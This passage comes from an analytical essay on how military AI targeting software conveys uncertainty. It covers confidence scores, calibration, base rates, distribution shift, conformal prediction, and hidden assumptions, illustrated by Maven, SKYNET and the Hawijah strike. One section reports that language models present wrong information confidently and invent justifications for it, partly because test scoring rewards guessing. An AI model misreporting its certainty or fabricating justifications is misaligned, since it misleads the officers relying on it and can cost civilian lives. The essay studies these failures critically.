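The first question on that checklist is whether the person in control knows how wrong an output may be. Targeting software usually addresses this with a confidence score, a number the model attaches to each output. An officer might see a box around the truck and, beside it, "launcher, 94%". Whether 94 in 100 such trucks are launchers, as she would naturally assume, depends on things the score doesn't show, including what the test images looked like and how many launchers there are in the district.

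### Where the uncertainty comes from

The ICRC's *Decisions, Decisions, Decisions*, by Holland Michel, lists eight sources of uncertainty in decision support, most of which are older than machine learning. Data can be inaccurate. Early in the 2003 Iraq war, for example, American forces often located targets with coordinates accurate only to within 100 metres. Data can also be incomplete without appearing so. A camera that can't see through a roof shows an empty yard whether or not a launcher is under the roof.

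An enemy can falsify data, for instance by broadcasting fake radio signals. People can get the settings wrong. When an American aircraft attacked a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, in 2015, its operators had not loaded the list of protected sites into its guidance system, and Holland Michel says this contributed to the mistake. A display can also mislead when the data and the model are fine, and confusing displays contributed to the American shootdown of an airliner, Iran Air 655, in 1988.

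Any prediction is uncertain. A program that forecasts which road a truck will take, for example, is making a statistical estimate. Uncertainty can also arise because a model leaves out something that matters, such as an air defence program that classifies approaching aircraft but ignores the signals airliners broadcast to identify themselves, or because the user is tired or frightened. Machine learning adds another source of uncertainty, because even very good models tend to fail on inputs unlike those they learned from, and the difference may be subtle.

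The table applies these eight sources to the truck and asks whether the 94% beside the label would reflect each of them.

| Source | What it could mean for the truck | Would the score reflect it? |
|---|---|---|
| Inaccurate data | Dust blurs the footage | Partly, if the training images included dust |
| Falsified data | The enemy has built a decoy launcher | No |
| Wrong settings | Someone left the warehouse off the list of protected sites | No |
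| Display | The label appears over the wrong vehicle | No |
| Prediction | The truck may drive away, or may be about to fire | Only if engineers built the model to predict it |
| Incomplete model | The model has no category for water tankers | No |
| User | The officer has been awake for 20 hours | No |
| Unlike the training data | Snow covers the truck | Unreliably |

Confidence scores are not meant to cover factors such as how much sleep an officer has had. But she has to make a single decision about a truck, and only the uncertainty about the truck's label has a number. Holland Michel points out that the other uncertainties have no common unit. Uncertainty about an object's location is measured in metres, for example, but uncertainty about its speed is not. Some kinds, such as whether something exists that no sensor has picked up, may be impossible to express. For the most part, there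 is no accepted standard for conveying even one of these kinds of uncertainty.

### Chance and ignorance

Suppose a laboratory has tossed a coin a million times and found it to be fair. The probability of heads is 50%. A sensible person might also say 50% for a stranger's coin that may be bent, but because she doesn't know which side it favors, if either. More tosses would teach her a great deal about the stranger's coin and almost nothing about the laboratory's.

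Statisticians call the first situation aleatoric uncertainty, meaning chance in the world, and the second epistemic uncertainty, meaning a lack of knowledge. Ayla Reed, a US Air Force major, applies the distinction to military AI in *Uncertainty Quantification* (2023). Reed describes aleatoric uncertainty as randomness in the data that nobody can explain, and attributes epistemic uncertainty mainly to too little training data.

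Both kinds of uncertainty can affect the truck's score. From 5,000 metres through dust, a launcher and a water tanker may produce the same few grey pixels. A model trained on thousands of such images, half of them launchers, should give a score of about 50%, and more training images of the same kind won't improve on that. A lower pass by the drone would improve it, so what counts as chance depends on the sensor as well as on the world. If the model was trained only on summer images and the truck is covered in snow, better footage may not help, because its training data included no snow-covered trucks.

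A score can express the uncertainty of the dusty image quite well, because the model could learn that uncertainty from its training data. But it expresses the uncertainty of the snowy image badly, because the model does the same calculation on a snowy truck as on a familiar one and produces the same sort of number.

Some uncertainty will remain whatever the training data. CSET, the Georgetown centre that also published *Beyond Targeting*, makes this point in a 2025 report on AI in military decision-making. The report distinguishes predictions that rest on physical laws, such as where a shell will land, from predictions about what people will do, for which there are no accurate models and little direct data. A program may forecast fairly well where the truck could be in ten minutes, but it is much harder to predict whether the driver intends to fire. Showing both predictions as percentages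 on the same screen hides this difference.

### How a model produces a percentage

Lowrance, Harris and Pfaff, in *Expediting the Targeting Process Responsibly using Artificial Intelligence*, a proposal from the US Army War College, describe the usual method. A neural network turns the pixels into one raw number for each category it knows. A formula called softmax then converts the raw numbers into scores between 0 and 1:

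score for a category = e^(its raw number) ÷ the sum of e^(raw number) over all categories

Say the categories are launcher, cargo truck and tank, and the raw numbers are 4, 1 and 0. Then e⁴ is about 54.6, e¹ is about 2.7 and e⁰ is 1, which add up to 58.3. Dividing each by that total gives scores of 93.6%, 4.7% and 1.7%, and the screen shows "launcher, 94%".

These scores add up to 100% whatever the camera is pointing at. If the truck is really a water tanker, the full 100% is still divided among launcher, cargo truck and tank, because those are the only categories. Many engineers add an "other" category or score each category separately, but this mainly helps with objects they thought to include in training.

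Lowrance and colleagues write that each of these outputs "can be interpreted as the probability" that the target is in the image. The formula guarantees only that the numbers have the form of probabilities, so someone has to check their accuracy by comparing them with what is actually in the images.

### Calibration

A model is calibrated if its outputs are right as often as their scores imply. Among all the labels with a score of 80%, 80% should be correct, and the same should hold at every other score. (Engineers also speak of calibrating an instrument, meaning adjusting its settings, which is the sense Holland Michel uses.)

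The standard measure of how far a model falls short is the expected calibration error. Testers run the model on images whose true contents they know and sort the outputs into bands by score. In each band they take the gap between the average score and the share of outputs that were correct, and they weight it by the band's share of all outputs:

expected calibration error = sum over bands of (outputs in band ÷ all outputs) × |share correct − average score|

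Here is an invented test with 1,000 outputs.

| Average score in band | Outputs | Share correct | Gap, in points | Gap × share of outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 500 | 90% | 5 | 2.5 |
| 75% | 300 | 60% | 15 | 4.5 |
| 55% | 200 | 50% | 5 | 1.0 |

The expected calibration error is 8 points. This model is overconfident in every band, and worst in the middle.

A low calibration error is a good sign, but it doesn't make a model useful. If 1% of the vehicles in a district are military, a program that gives every vehicle a score of 1% is perfectly calibrated but can't distinguish military vehicles from civilian ones. The measure also averages over all outputs, while the software shows an officer, or acts on, only those that score above a threshold. When targets are rare, the error among those outputs can be very different from the average.

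### When most vehicles are not targets

Suppose a drone surveys 10,000 vehicles, of which 100 are military. A detector that catches 90% of the military vehicles and wrongly flags 2% of the others will flag 90 military vehicles and 198 others, so fewer than a third of the flagged vehicles are military.

The detector flags 90 of the 100 military vehicles and 198 (2%) of the 9,900 civilian ones. Of the 288 vehicles it flags, 31% are military and the rest are civilian.

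The detector is still 98% accurate. It classifies 9,792 of the 10,000 vehicles correctly, mostly by leaving civilian cars unflagged, and a program that never flagged anything would be 99% accurate. The expected calibration error can also look small. If every flag carries a score of 90%, and every other vehicle a score that matches the truth, the scores on the flags are about 59 points too high. But flags are under 3% of the outputs, so the error for the whole test is only about 1.7 points. A ministry could publish that figure in good faith even though an officer who relied on the scores would be badly misled.

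How much a flag is worth depends on the share of military vehicles in the area.

| Military vehicles among 10,000 | Correct flags | Wrong flags | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 200 | 4% |
| 100 | 90 | 198 | 31% |
| 500 | 450 | 190 | 70% |
| 1,000 | 900 | 180 | 83% |
| 5,000 | 4,500 | 100 | 98% |

The detector is the same in every row. It flags 90% of military vehicles and 2% of civilian ones, so a flag multiplies the odds that a vehicle is military by 45. In the original example, the odds rise from 1 to 99 to 45 to 99, a probability of 31%. An officer can do this on paper with the factor of 45, which has to come from tests, and a rough estimate of how common military vehicles are, which has to come from someone who knows the place.

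A higher threshold makes flags more reliable, but the software misses more military vehicles. Suppose it reduced the share of vehicles flagged to 0.2% of civilian ones and 70% of military ones. There would be 70 correct flags and about 20 wrong ones, so a flag would be right 78% of the time, but the software would miss 30 military vehicles instead of 10. The right balance depends on the consequences of missing a launcher and of destroying a tanker, which can't be determined from the model.

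### When the images change

Going from a military depot to a market town changes the mix of vehicles, and arithmetic can correct for that if someone knows the new mix. Distribution shift is harder to correct for when the images themselves look different, because the rates of 90% and 2% may no longer hold.

*This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate* (Tucker, 2021) describes the best-known military example. The US Air Force first gave an experimental target recognition program data from a sensor that looked for one surface-to-surface missile at an oblique angle. It then switched to a different sensor that looked for several missiles from almost directly above. Major General Daniel Simpson, a senior intelligence officer, said the program was right "maybe about 25 percent of the time" after the switch.

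The 90% in the headline was the program's own confidence score, not a success rate from earlier tests. It stayed at 90% while accuracy was only 25%, a gap of about 65 points. If the scores had fallen to 25% as well, any sensible threshold would have hidden the program's labels, leaving it useless but fairly safe. Simpson called the program "confidently wrong" and blamed the choice of training data.

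His account was a remark at a public event, gave no sample size, and concerned one experimental program using models from 2021, which are now old. It shows that this can happen, but is weak evidence of how often it does. But the cause remains. Missy Cummings, a researcher and former navy pilot, told Tucker that models become brittle when the training data contain too many images from one vantage point. Carmakers can fix that by collecting more pictures of pedestrians, but militaries can rarely get pictures of foreign missiles from every angle.

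A score that stays high on unfamiliar images matters more when it also determines who checks the target. Lowrance and colleagues propose a controller that takes two inputs for each detection, the model's confidence and the commander's tolerance for risk, which is set with a dial. Humans must verify every step when both are low, but when both are high, software does everything up to the last step, where an officer authorises the fire mission. They want to avoid a queue for analysts because satellites and AI might produce thousands of possible targets in a short time, and waiting gives the enemy time to move.

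That is a reasonable way to ration attention if the scores are calibrated. With scores like those in the Air Force test, a commander willing to take risks would have sent mostly wrong detections down the route with the fewest checks. Lowrance and colleagues acknowledge that classifiers err on inputs unlike their training data, and they want regular retraining and analysts who spot-check images without cues from the AI. They also rely on the officer at the end of the process, but the target would have reached her without anyone examining it.

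### Maven's published accuracy

The few public figures on Maven's accuracy are second-hand. Livingstone (2026), in *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push*, says that Maven correctly identifies objects about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts. Maven's rate falls below 30% in bad weather or poor visibility. Livingstone attributes the figures to Pentagon data that Bloomberg published in 2024.

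These figures are ambiguous, because "correctly identifies" could mean the share of real objects that the software finds or the share of its labels that are right. In the vehicle example, the first is 90% and the second 31%, for the same detector on the same day. Livingstone gives only an overall rate for human analysts, so the figures don't show how much their accuracy also drops in fog. The data are at least two years old, and the Pentagon has spent heavily on the system since. The figures are therefore weak evidence about Maven in late 2026, but good evidence that its accuracy has depended a great deal on conditions.

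Manson's history of the project supports that last point. According to *Point, click, destroy*, a review of the book, models with a 70% success rate in Afghanistan dropped to 30% in the Philippines, where people walked in front of green jungle instead of dusty yellow ground. The software also struggled with Ukrainian snow, and with Russian tanks that had lost their turrets. Training a single algorithm might take 10,000 accurately labelled images. That helps explain why adapting the software to a new theatre is slow, since somebody has to collect and label pictures of the place first.

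The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which analyses imagery for the US government, took over the imagery side of Maven in January 2023. NGA's *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence* describes Maven as able to tell an object from a non-object "with high accuracy". Since then the agency has set formal criteria for evaluating models, including a standard model card that summarises what a model is for and how it performed in tests. By 2025 it had accredited two models, one of them in Maven, according to MeriTalk, a news site that covers government technology. This is progress because it makes someone responsible for measuring how models perform. But a card describes the model and not the officer's footage, so she would still have to work out whether her footage resembles the footage in the tests.

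### Better ways to measure uncertainty

Engineers have several methods for making scores more honest, and each depends on a different condition.

Recalibration takes the least work of these methods. In a common version, temperature scaling, engineers divide all the raw numbers by a constant before applying softmax. With a constant of 2, the truck's 4, 1 and 0 become 2, 0.5 and 0, and the scores become 74%, 16% and 10%. The label is still "launcher", but its score is lower. Engineers choose the constant that makes the scores best fit the correct labels on images kept out of training. The method therefore corrects overconfidence on images like those. A constant chosen using desert images may be wrong for the jungle, and finding the right one requires labelled images from the jungle.

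An ensemble is a more direct way to detect inputs that a model's training did not prepare it for. Engineers train several models on the same task, varying the random starting point or the selection of data, and compare their scores. If five models all give the truck 54%, the image is probably ambiguous. If they give 90%, 90%, 60%, 20% and 10%, the average is still 54%, but such a wide spread is typical of inputs that none of the models learned to handle. An ensemble needs several times as much computing, which is a problem on a small drone. Its models can also make the same mistake, so five models trained only on oblique images may give similar scores to a missile seen from above and all be wrong.

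Another option is abstention, in which the software withholds its label when the score is too low and passes the image to a person. In the invented calibration test above, the model was right on 730 of its 1,000 outputs. If it had withheld every label outside the top band, it would have been right on 450 of the remaining 500, raising its accuracy from 73% to 90%, but people would have had to examine the other 500 images. Abstention works only while wrong outputs tend to have lower scores than right ones, so a threshold of 75% might have stopped very little in the Air Force test. Some engineers add a separate check on whether an image resembles the training data. That could catch a change of angle, but it is less likely to catch a good decoy, which the enemy has made to resemble the training data.

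### Conformal prediction and its guarantee

With conformal prediction, the software gives a set of labels instead of one label with a score, with a mathematical guarantee that the set contains the true label at least, say, 90% of the time.

Engineers take some labelled images that the model has not seen, perhaps 99 of them. For each image, they subtract the score the model gave the true label from 1, so a larger result means a worse prediction. They sort the 99 results from smallest to largest and take the 90th. (In general, they add one to the number of images, multiply by the desired rate, here 100 × 0.9, and round up to find which result to take.) If the 90th result is 0.85, the software then lists, for each new image, every label with a score of at least 0.15.

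With the recalibrated scores, the truck would get the set "launcher, cargo truck", because the scores for those two labels, 74% and 16%, pass the threshold and the tank's 10% doesn't. An officer may find this more useful than a percentage, because she can see that the software can't rule out a cargo truck and can check the footage for details that distinguish one from a launcher.

The guarantee holds however bad the model is, because a poor model produces longer lists. It requires only that the new cases resemble the calibration cases. More exactly, the cases must be exchangeable, meaning that shuffling them all together would not change their probabilities. Under that condition, the chance that a new case does worse than the 90th-best of the 99 calibration cases is at most 10%.

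Even then, the guarantee holds only on average across all cases. Among the 10,000 vehicles, software that always gave the single answer "civilian" would be right 99% of the time and would easily meet a 90% guarantee while missing every military vehicle. Engineers can prevent this by calibrating each category separately, but then they need enough labelled examples of launchers. The guarantee also does not cover the subset of vehicles that the officer sees. If she sees only those the software lists as launchers, the error rate among them may be much higher than 10%.

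In war, new cases may not resemble the ones used for calibration. Snow or jungle can change the images, and methods exist for adjusting the calibration when engineers can measure the change or quickly learn which outputs were wrong. An enemy can also create the mismatch deliberately. Once he works out what the software recognises, he hides his launchers and puts out decoys, so the new cases are on the battlefield partly because the software gets them wrong. He has no reason to stop when 10% of these tricks succeed, so the error rate can rise above that, and calibration data collected earlier cannot represent tricks he has not yet invented.

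Ihor Matviyuk, who runs a Ukrainian company that makes semi-autonomous drones, told Livingstone that automatic targeting captures less than half of the targets because they are all camouflaged. He thinks it works well in large offensives against targets that are not hidden. This is one manufacturer's estimate, though he has a commercial interest in giving a higher number.

### How sure is a language model?

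Language models raise a similar problem. Livingstone writes in Air Force Times that Maven uses Claude to rank targets by strategic importance. A ranking or a summary of intelligence reports doesn't come with a softmax score for "this is true", so an officer who wants a number for its reliability has to get it some other way.

One candidate for a confidence score is the probability that the model assigns to each word fragment as it writes, which measures how predictable the wording is. Even when all its likely answers identify the truck as a launcher, the model may divide its probability among "launcher", "missile truck" and "firing vehicle". A false statement can also have a very high probability if it uses stock phrases.

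Alternatively, the officer can ask the model how sure it is, and it may write "about 85%". The model generates that figure as text, the same way it generates the summary. The figure could still be calibrated, and testers can check by asking the model a thousand questions with known answers and computing the expected calibration error, as they would for a detector. But a summary of forty reports about a warehouse usually has no answer key, and good calibration on general knowledge questions may not carry over to it, just as a detector's calibration in the desert may not carry over to the jungle.

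A third approach is to ask the model the same question repeatedly and see how often the answers agree. Like an ensemble, this can expose guesswork, but not an error the model makes every time, such as relying on a false report.

The way language models are tested is another reason to expect overconfidence. Many tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". On such a test, a guess with a 20% chance of being right scores 0.2 points on average, while "I don't know" scores zero. If wrong answers lost a point, the same guess would average −0.6 points, and "I don't know" would be the better answer. Developers who tune models to do well on tests without this penalty are rewarding guesses.

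CSET's 2025 report warns commanders that language models can present incorrect information confidently, invent justifications for it, and make users more willing to accept a wrong recommendation. The invented justifications are the biggest problem for an officer who wants to check a recommendation, because a fluent but false account of why a warehouse matters looks like evidence.

### Reed's proposal to attach uncertainty to everything

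Most of these methods concern a single model, but a target recommendation draws on many instruments and programs, each with its own errors. Reed proposes a military standard that would require every piece of information in a digital system to carry metadata recording its uncertainty. This record would stay attached as other systems used the information.

She borrows the idea from metrology, the science of measurement, in which a measurement consists of a best estimate and a statement of uncertainty. An error is the difference between a measured value and the true one, which nobody knows at the time. The uncertainty is the range that allows for many possible errors, and people can estimate it in advance. If an output y depends on inputs x₁, x₂ and so on, with uncertainties u₁, u₂ and so on, and the errors are independent, the standard formula for combining them is:

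u(y)² = (∂y/∂x₁)² u₁² + (∂y/∂x₂)² u₂² + …

Each derivative measures how strongly the output reacts to that input. Suppose the drone's own position is known to within 5 metres and its camera's direction to within half a degree. At a range of 2,000 metres, half a degree is about 17 metres on the ground. The truck's position is therefore uncertain by the square root of 5² + 17², or about 18 metres, which could put the strike on the warehouse next door. Most of this uncertainty comes from the camera, so a steadier camera would reduce it a lot, while a perfect satellite fix would reduce it only to 17 metres.

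Reed wants the records even for equipment that contains no AI, such as the reader mechanics use to find faults in an F-16, because somebody may later feed its data into a model that forecasts maintenance for the whole fleet. She also wants commanders to set minimum levels of certainty for different actions. In her space surveillance example, software could update the catalogue by itself if its certainty about an object's identity exceeded 95%. Between 75% and 95%, it could look for a match in signals intelligence or send the case to a person.

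Reed's proposal would give an officer information specific to each output, which the official promises about AI do not, and would show her which input contributed most to the doubt. Investigators could trace a bad result back to the component that caused it. But her thresholds are subject to every problem of calibration. The safety of a rule that lets software act alone above 95% confidence depends on how accurate that figure is, and Reed would have the machine itself report it.

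Reed acknowledges other difficulties. The records mostly don't exist, because measuring the uncertainty of instruments is costly and there are many competing ways to estimate it for models. She thinks calculating the combined figure in real time is probably feasible for an engagement involving a wing or a battalion, but perhaps not for a whole campaign. The combined figure may also become useless. If a recommendation depends on ten components and each has a 95% chance of being sound, the chance that all ten are sound is only about 60%, and in very complex systems the uncertainty approaches 100%. Reed suggests this may be a mathematical version of the fog of war. She argues that the individual records would still be useful, since a commander could see which factors deserve confidence. How people read such figures is a separate problem, and she recommends testing the displays on the people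 who will use them.

Some of the numbers would be guesses. Engineers can measure how precisely a camera points, but nobody has a rate for how often an enemy fakes a particular video feed. If an analyst enters 2% because the form requires a figure, it will go into the formula in the same way as the measured ones. Reed distinguishes uncertainties that people have measured from those they have estimated statistically, and the standard would have to keep that distinction visible at every step up to the officer.

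Her most important concession is that putting a number on how good or bad the model's starting assumptions are "would still be a problem", even with the whole system in place. The records might give the truck's position to the metre and the image quality to a decimal place. But if the software treats netting as a sign of a launcher, all those figures could be correct and the truck could still be a water tanker.

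## Assumptions built into a target recommendation

A camera can detect netting over a truck, but concluding that the netting indicates a launcher requires an assumption about how soldiers and farmers behave. Holland Michel's report for the ICRC makes this point about decision support in general. Instruments can measure an object's size, position and speed, with some error, while the meaning of those characteristics has to be assumed. The number of calls between two phones is a fact, but concluding that the calls show two people working for the same organisation requires an assumption, as does concluding that each phone has only one user.

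Software needs assumptions to turn pixels and call records into a target recommendation. Many of them hold most of the time, but an assumption that holds in one town may fail in the next, so the officer needs to know which ones a recommendation depends on.

### Assumption, uncertainty and bias

In an article for Just Security, a website on law and national security, Holland Michel cites reporting that regularly changing one's phone number can count, along with other indicators, towards classifying a person in Gaza as a combatant.

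Suppose software flags a man because his phone number has changed three times this year. That record is uncertain, since the phone company may have merged two customers' records, or his brother may have been using one of the phones. Better records would reduce the uncertainty, but even perfect records would not test the assumption that people who often change their numbers tend to be combatants. Using the software in Gaza introduces bias, because civilians there often change numbers after losing their phones or service in the military operations around them. Software built for quieter conditions will therefore wrongly flag displaced civilians more often than people whose neighbourhoods are intact.

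In an invented example, one person in 100 belongs to the armed group, and in a quiet year 30% of members and 1% of civilians change phone numbers often. Members are then 30 times as likely as civilians to be frequent changers, and about 23% of frequent changers are members. If bombardment raises the civilian rate to 20% while the members' rate stays the same, members are only 1.5 times as likely to be frequent changers, and only about 1.5% of frequent changers are members. This drop can happen without any change to the software or any error in the phone records.

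The remedies differ too. The officer can ask for better data if a record is doubtful, but if an assumption is doubtful, she has to ask someone who knows how people in that place use their phones. She can't do much about bias herself, but her commander can restrict where the staff use the software. Holland Michel thinks such restrictions are the best anyone can do, and that nobody should believe a claim to have "debiased" a system. The commander has to keep the restriction up to date, because a system that treated people evenly in the first month of a war may not do so in the sixth.

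### Rules that people write and rules that models learn

Holland Michel's article contrasts two ways that assumptions get into software. In a traditional program, someone writes a rule, for example that any object flying towards the user faster than 300 knots is a potential threat and gets a red cursor. Commercial airliners often fly faster than that, sometimes towards military bases. An officer who has read the rule can see the problem at once, and can discount red cursors along airline routes or ask the programmers to add an exception.

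In machine learning, the same assumption can appear without anyone writing it. Engineers might train a model on recorded flights that operators have labelled "threat" or "not a threat". If the threats were mostly fast and approaching, the model will probably label any fast, approaching aircraft a threat. But suppose the recordings come from exercises in which jets played the attackers and the only other aircraft were helicopters. Speed would separate the two groups perfectly, but so might altitude or the strength of the radar return. The model could learn to rely on any of these or on a mixture, and the engineers would not know which. Tests on other recordings from the same exercises would give nearly perfect results whichever features the model used, because those recordings contain no airliners.

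To find out what a model assumes about speed, the engineers would have to probe it, for instance by giving it the same flight at 250, 300 and 350 knots and watching when the label changes. This only tests assumptions that somebody already suspects. The ICRC's report says that in a sense each of a model's millions of parameters represents an assumption. This is loose, since a single parameter seldom means anything alone, but it conveys why nobody can give an officer the complete list.

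A civilian case shows that a program can learn an assumption from its training data without anyone writing it as a rule. Amazon developed a program to vet job applicants and trained it on records from years in which the company had hired men more often than women. The program learned that pattern and marked down applications that contained words related to women.

Holland Michel is right that a bad assumption is not a malfunction. A diagnostic check on the software that marks airliners as threats would find nothing to repair. He concludes that an AI system that leads people to kill a child has done exactly what its designers built it to do, and that the humans are the ones who erred. He would like people to stop saying that the machine got it wrong. But it is strange not to say so when a system labels a water tanker as a launcher, and he writes in his own ICRC report that decision support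 systems "can and do fail".

### Where assumptions hide

Assumptions in the training labels are easy to overlook because engineers treat the labels as the truth when they test the model. If the people who labelled the training images marked every man with a rifle as a fighter, the model will do the same to hunters and police officers. It will still score well in testing, because the test images carry the same labels. A photographer may also be at risk if his equipment resembles a weapon in the sensor data. Even when someone is correctly labelled "carrying a weapon", treating them as a lawful target requires further assumptions, because carrying a weapon is not enough to make them one.

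Nobody can directly measure whether someone belongs to an armed group or intends to attack, so software relies on proxies, or measurable stand-ins. An analysis of phone calls may treat the person who receives the most calls as a leader, though he could be a mechanic with many customers. Two fighters who speak every day may seem to be working together, but they could be cousins. People digging beside a road at night look like insurgents planting a bomb, but in some countries road crews work at night because it is cooler.

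Adding conditions doesn't always make a target recommendation more reliable. The ICRC's report describes a model that is more likely to mark a vehicle as hostile if it drives unusually, comes from a particular area and appears soon after an attack nearby. A family fleeing the attack would meet all three conditions.

Whoever sets a threshold judges which error is worse, with a particular place and time in mind. Future tools may adjust their own thresholds, for example by treating objects as threats more readily at certain hours or when friendly troops are close. The same truck could then be labelled a threat at midnight but not at noon. That may be sensible, but an officer who sees only the word "threat" can't tell whether the label is due to the truck's behaviour or the time of day.

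Database records go out of date. A record that describes a building as a barracks was presumably true when somebody entered it, but software may use it years later as if it were still true. If 5% of such buildings change use each year, only about 60% of ten-year-old records are still right (0.95^10 ≈ 0.60). Outdated data is one explanation offered for the strike on a school in Minab, Iran, in 2026. Often the officer's only hint that a record is outdated would be its entry date, which the software may not show.

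Planning software also needs a goal, which someone has to express in numbers. Suppose a program ranks targets by multiplying each one's value by the chance of destroying it. A launcher worth 10 points with a 50% chance scores 5, and a fuel truck worth 6 with a 90% chance scores 5.4, so the fuel truck goes first. If the analyst had valued the fuel truck at 5, it would have scored 4.5 and the launcher would have gone first. The formula doesn't include civilians. The ICRC's report gives a real example from weapons planning, a measure of success that counts serious or lethal wounds to standing personnel from a warhead's fragments. That measure may fairly describe what a warhead does, but it leaves out most of what a commander wants, such as holding a town without turning its people against her.

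Finally, every prediction assumes that features associated with an event in the past will be associated with it again. When software labels a vehicle a threat, it has found that the vehicle shares features with earlier threats. Such predictions can reinforce themselves. If a staff has searched one district more than others, its records contain more threats there, and the software directs the next search to the same district. If the staff then records everyone it attacks as an enemy, those records become training examples that seem to confirm the original assumption.

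### SKYNET and the journalist

SKYNET, an American data analytics system, analysed people's locations and mobile phone use to estimate how likely they were to belong to Al Qaeda. According to the ICRC's report, it gave a well-known journalist a high probability of membership, higher than that of many actual members.

The data behind his score may all have been accurate, but concluding from it that he was a member required three assumptions: that the person carrying the phone was its owner, that someone who goes where members go and calls the people they call is connected with them, and that the connection is membership. The third assumption fails for a reporter who covers the group, because his job is to go where its members are and talk to them. A member who stays at home and rarely uses a phone would produce much less data for such a system to score, which may be how a journalist ranked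 above actual members.

Knowing his occupation would have helped. It was not in the data, but anyone who followed the news in the region could have supplied it. The usual remedies for uncertainty would not have helped. Raising the threshold would have removed the lower-scoring members from the list before it removed him. Recalibrating the scores by temperature scaling would have changed their values but kept their order. More data about his phone would probably have raised his score, since it would have recorded more meetings with members.

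One case doesn't show how often SKYNET scored innocent people this highly, and a high score is not a decision to attack. Analysts who knew who he was could have discarded the score. A less famous person with the same pattern of travel and calls, such as a driver who worked for journalists, would have depended on someone checking who they were.

### The bomb factory at Hawijah

The assumption behind a strike in June 2015 was much simpler, and people inside the military knew about it. The target was an Islamic State vehicle-bomb factory in a densely populated area of Al Hawijah, Iraq. The staff's collateral damage estimate forecast little civilian harm, but the strike killed 70 civilians.

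The model behind the estimate did not account for secondary explosions, in which the attack sets off something already at the target. In effect, it forecast the harm from the weapon alone, but people read the result as a forecast of the harm from the whole strike. The difference is small for an attack on one person in open country but large for an attack on a building full of explosives among houses, and better data on the weapon's blast would not have removed it.

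A military official told US Central Command investigators that knowing the target was a bomb factory should have made it unreasonable to rely on the estimate. According to another investigation, into a strike in Raqqa, Syria, on 11 July 2015, secondary explosions "are not included" in the methodology. The omission therefore came from the method rather than from one analyst's mistake.

The ICRC's report compares this with a strike in Mosul, Iraq, on 17 March 2017, which caused 105 civilian casualties. The estimate for that strike also did not account for a secondary explosion. The analysts knew that civilians were present but not that there might be explosives in the building, so knowing that the model left out secondary explosions would not have been enough to warn them. At Hawijah, the description of the target pointed to the risk, so anyone who also knew what the method left out could have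 recognised it.

Planners can also make such an estimate less accurate without meaning to. They sometimes adjust a strike plan until the forecast of civilian harm falls, often in a good-faith effort to protect people. Using a smaller bomb does protect the neighbours of an ordinary building. If the target is a bomb factory, however, a smaller bomb could lower the estimate without reducing the main danger, which is the explosives inside.

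### When a second detector agrees

A cautious officer might ask for a second source to confirm a flag before acting on it. The value of that confirmation depends on the assumption, seldom shown on screen, that the two sources' errors are independent.

The detector described earlier surveyed 10,000 vehicles and flagged 90 of the 100 military ones and 198 of the civilian ones, so a flag was right 31% of the time. If a second detector with the same accuracy checks the flagged vehicles, and its errors are independent of the first's, it flags 90% of the 90 military vehicles (81) and 2% of the 198 civilian ones (about 4). A vehicle flagged by both is then military 81 times in 85, or 95% of the time. Each flag multiplies the odds that a vehicle is military by 45, so two flags raise them from 1 to 99 to 2,025 to 99.

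If the second detector makes exactly the same mistakes as the first, it flags the same 90 correctly and the same 198 wrongly, so a double flag is right 31% of the time, the same as a single flag. Real detectors will usually fall somewhere between this case and fully independent errors.

| Second detector's mistakes | Military vehicles flagged by both | Civilian vehicles flagged by both | Share of double flags that are right |
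|---|---|---|---|
| Independent of the first's | 81 | 4 | 95% |
| Repeats a quarter of the first's false flags | 81 | 50 | 62% |
| Identical to the first's | 90 | 198 | 31% |

In every row, each detector on its own catches 90% of the military vehicles and wrongly flags 2% of the others. Testing the detectors separately therefore gives the same results for every row. To distinguish the rows, engineers have to run both detectors on the same vehicles and count the vehicles that both wrongly flag.

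Sources that agree about a target can share mistakes for many reasons. Two models trained on the same pictures may make the same errors, and dust in a video can mislead every program that analyses it. An intelligence report may mention a launcher because its writer saw the software's label, and the officer who reads it will think she has a second source. A different kind of sensor, such as radar alongside a camera, gives better confirmation, though a good decoy may fool both.

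The same problem affects scores built from several indicators about a person. Suppose frequent changes of phone number, frequent changes of address and contact with a known member each triple the odds of membership. If the indicators are independent, together they multiply the odds by 27, which raises a 1% chance to about 21%. But people who have fled a bombardment may lose their phones, move house and shelter beside strangers, all for the same reason. The three indicators may then carry little more information than one, which would raise the chance to only about 3%.

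### Several steps in one recommendation

When people pass a target from desk to desk, each of them can question what the others have assumed. When software does several of the steps and shows only the result, it makes assumptions at each step that its users don't see. The table lists what such software might assume about the truck beside the warehouse.

| Step | Possible assumption | Who might otherwise have questioned it |
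|---|---|---|
| Identification | A long vehicle under netting is a launcher | Imagery analyst |
| Nomination | A launcher in this place belongs to the enemy and works | Intelligence officer |
| Ranking | Launchers matter as much as they did last month | Targeting staff |
| Choice of weapon | The aim is to destroy the vehicle, and disabling it won't do | Weapons planner |
| Collateral damage estimate | The warehouse is empty at night and holds nothing that will explode | Analyst who prepares the estimate |

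Information also disappears between the steps. An identification program may give a vehicle a score of 74% for a launcher and 16% for a cargo truck. If the ranking program accepts only one category per vehicle, it receives "launcher", and later steps have no record that the vehicle might be a truck.

Worse, a mistake in one step can distort the check that should catch its consequences. Suppose the program that estimates civilian harm counts anyone within 20 metres of a launcher as part of its crew. If the truck labelled as a launcher is actually a water tanker, the people around it are probably villagers collecting water, but the program counts them as soldiers. The officer then sees a low estimate of civilian harm and may become more confident in the recommendation, although the estimate is low because of the same wrong label.

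The officer can approve or refuse the package, but she can't easily accept part of it. She may agree that the truck is a launcher but doubt that the warehouse is empty. The ICRC's report says that when a system is complex enough, her decision is reduced to whether to trust it. If she refuses, nobody learns which assumption she rejected, so the next recommendation may contain it again.

Merging steps has advantages. It avoids the mistakes people make when they copy targets between spreadsheets, and software can still show its intermediate results. *AI Decision Support Systems*, a policy memo by Rosen and Anderson-Samways from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, describes a hypothetical system that shows more than a button. It ranks targets and gives a confidence level, sources and a collateral damage estimate for each. When a target prepares to move, an analyst asks for new options that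 use only the forces already on station. The system shows that the available munition has a larger blast radius and updates the estimate.

An officer with that display could ask much better questions, but she would still see only the estimate and not what it leaves out. A display for the Hawijah factory with confidence levels, sources and an estimate could have looked entirely satisfactory.

### Language models that rank targets and draft justifications

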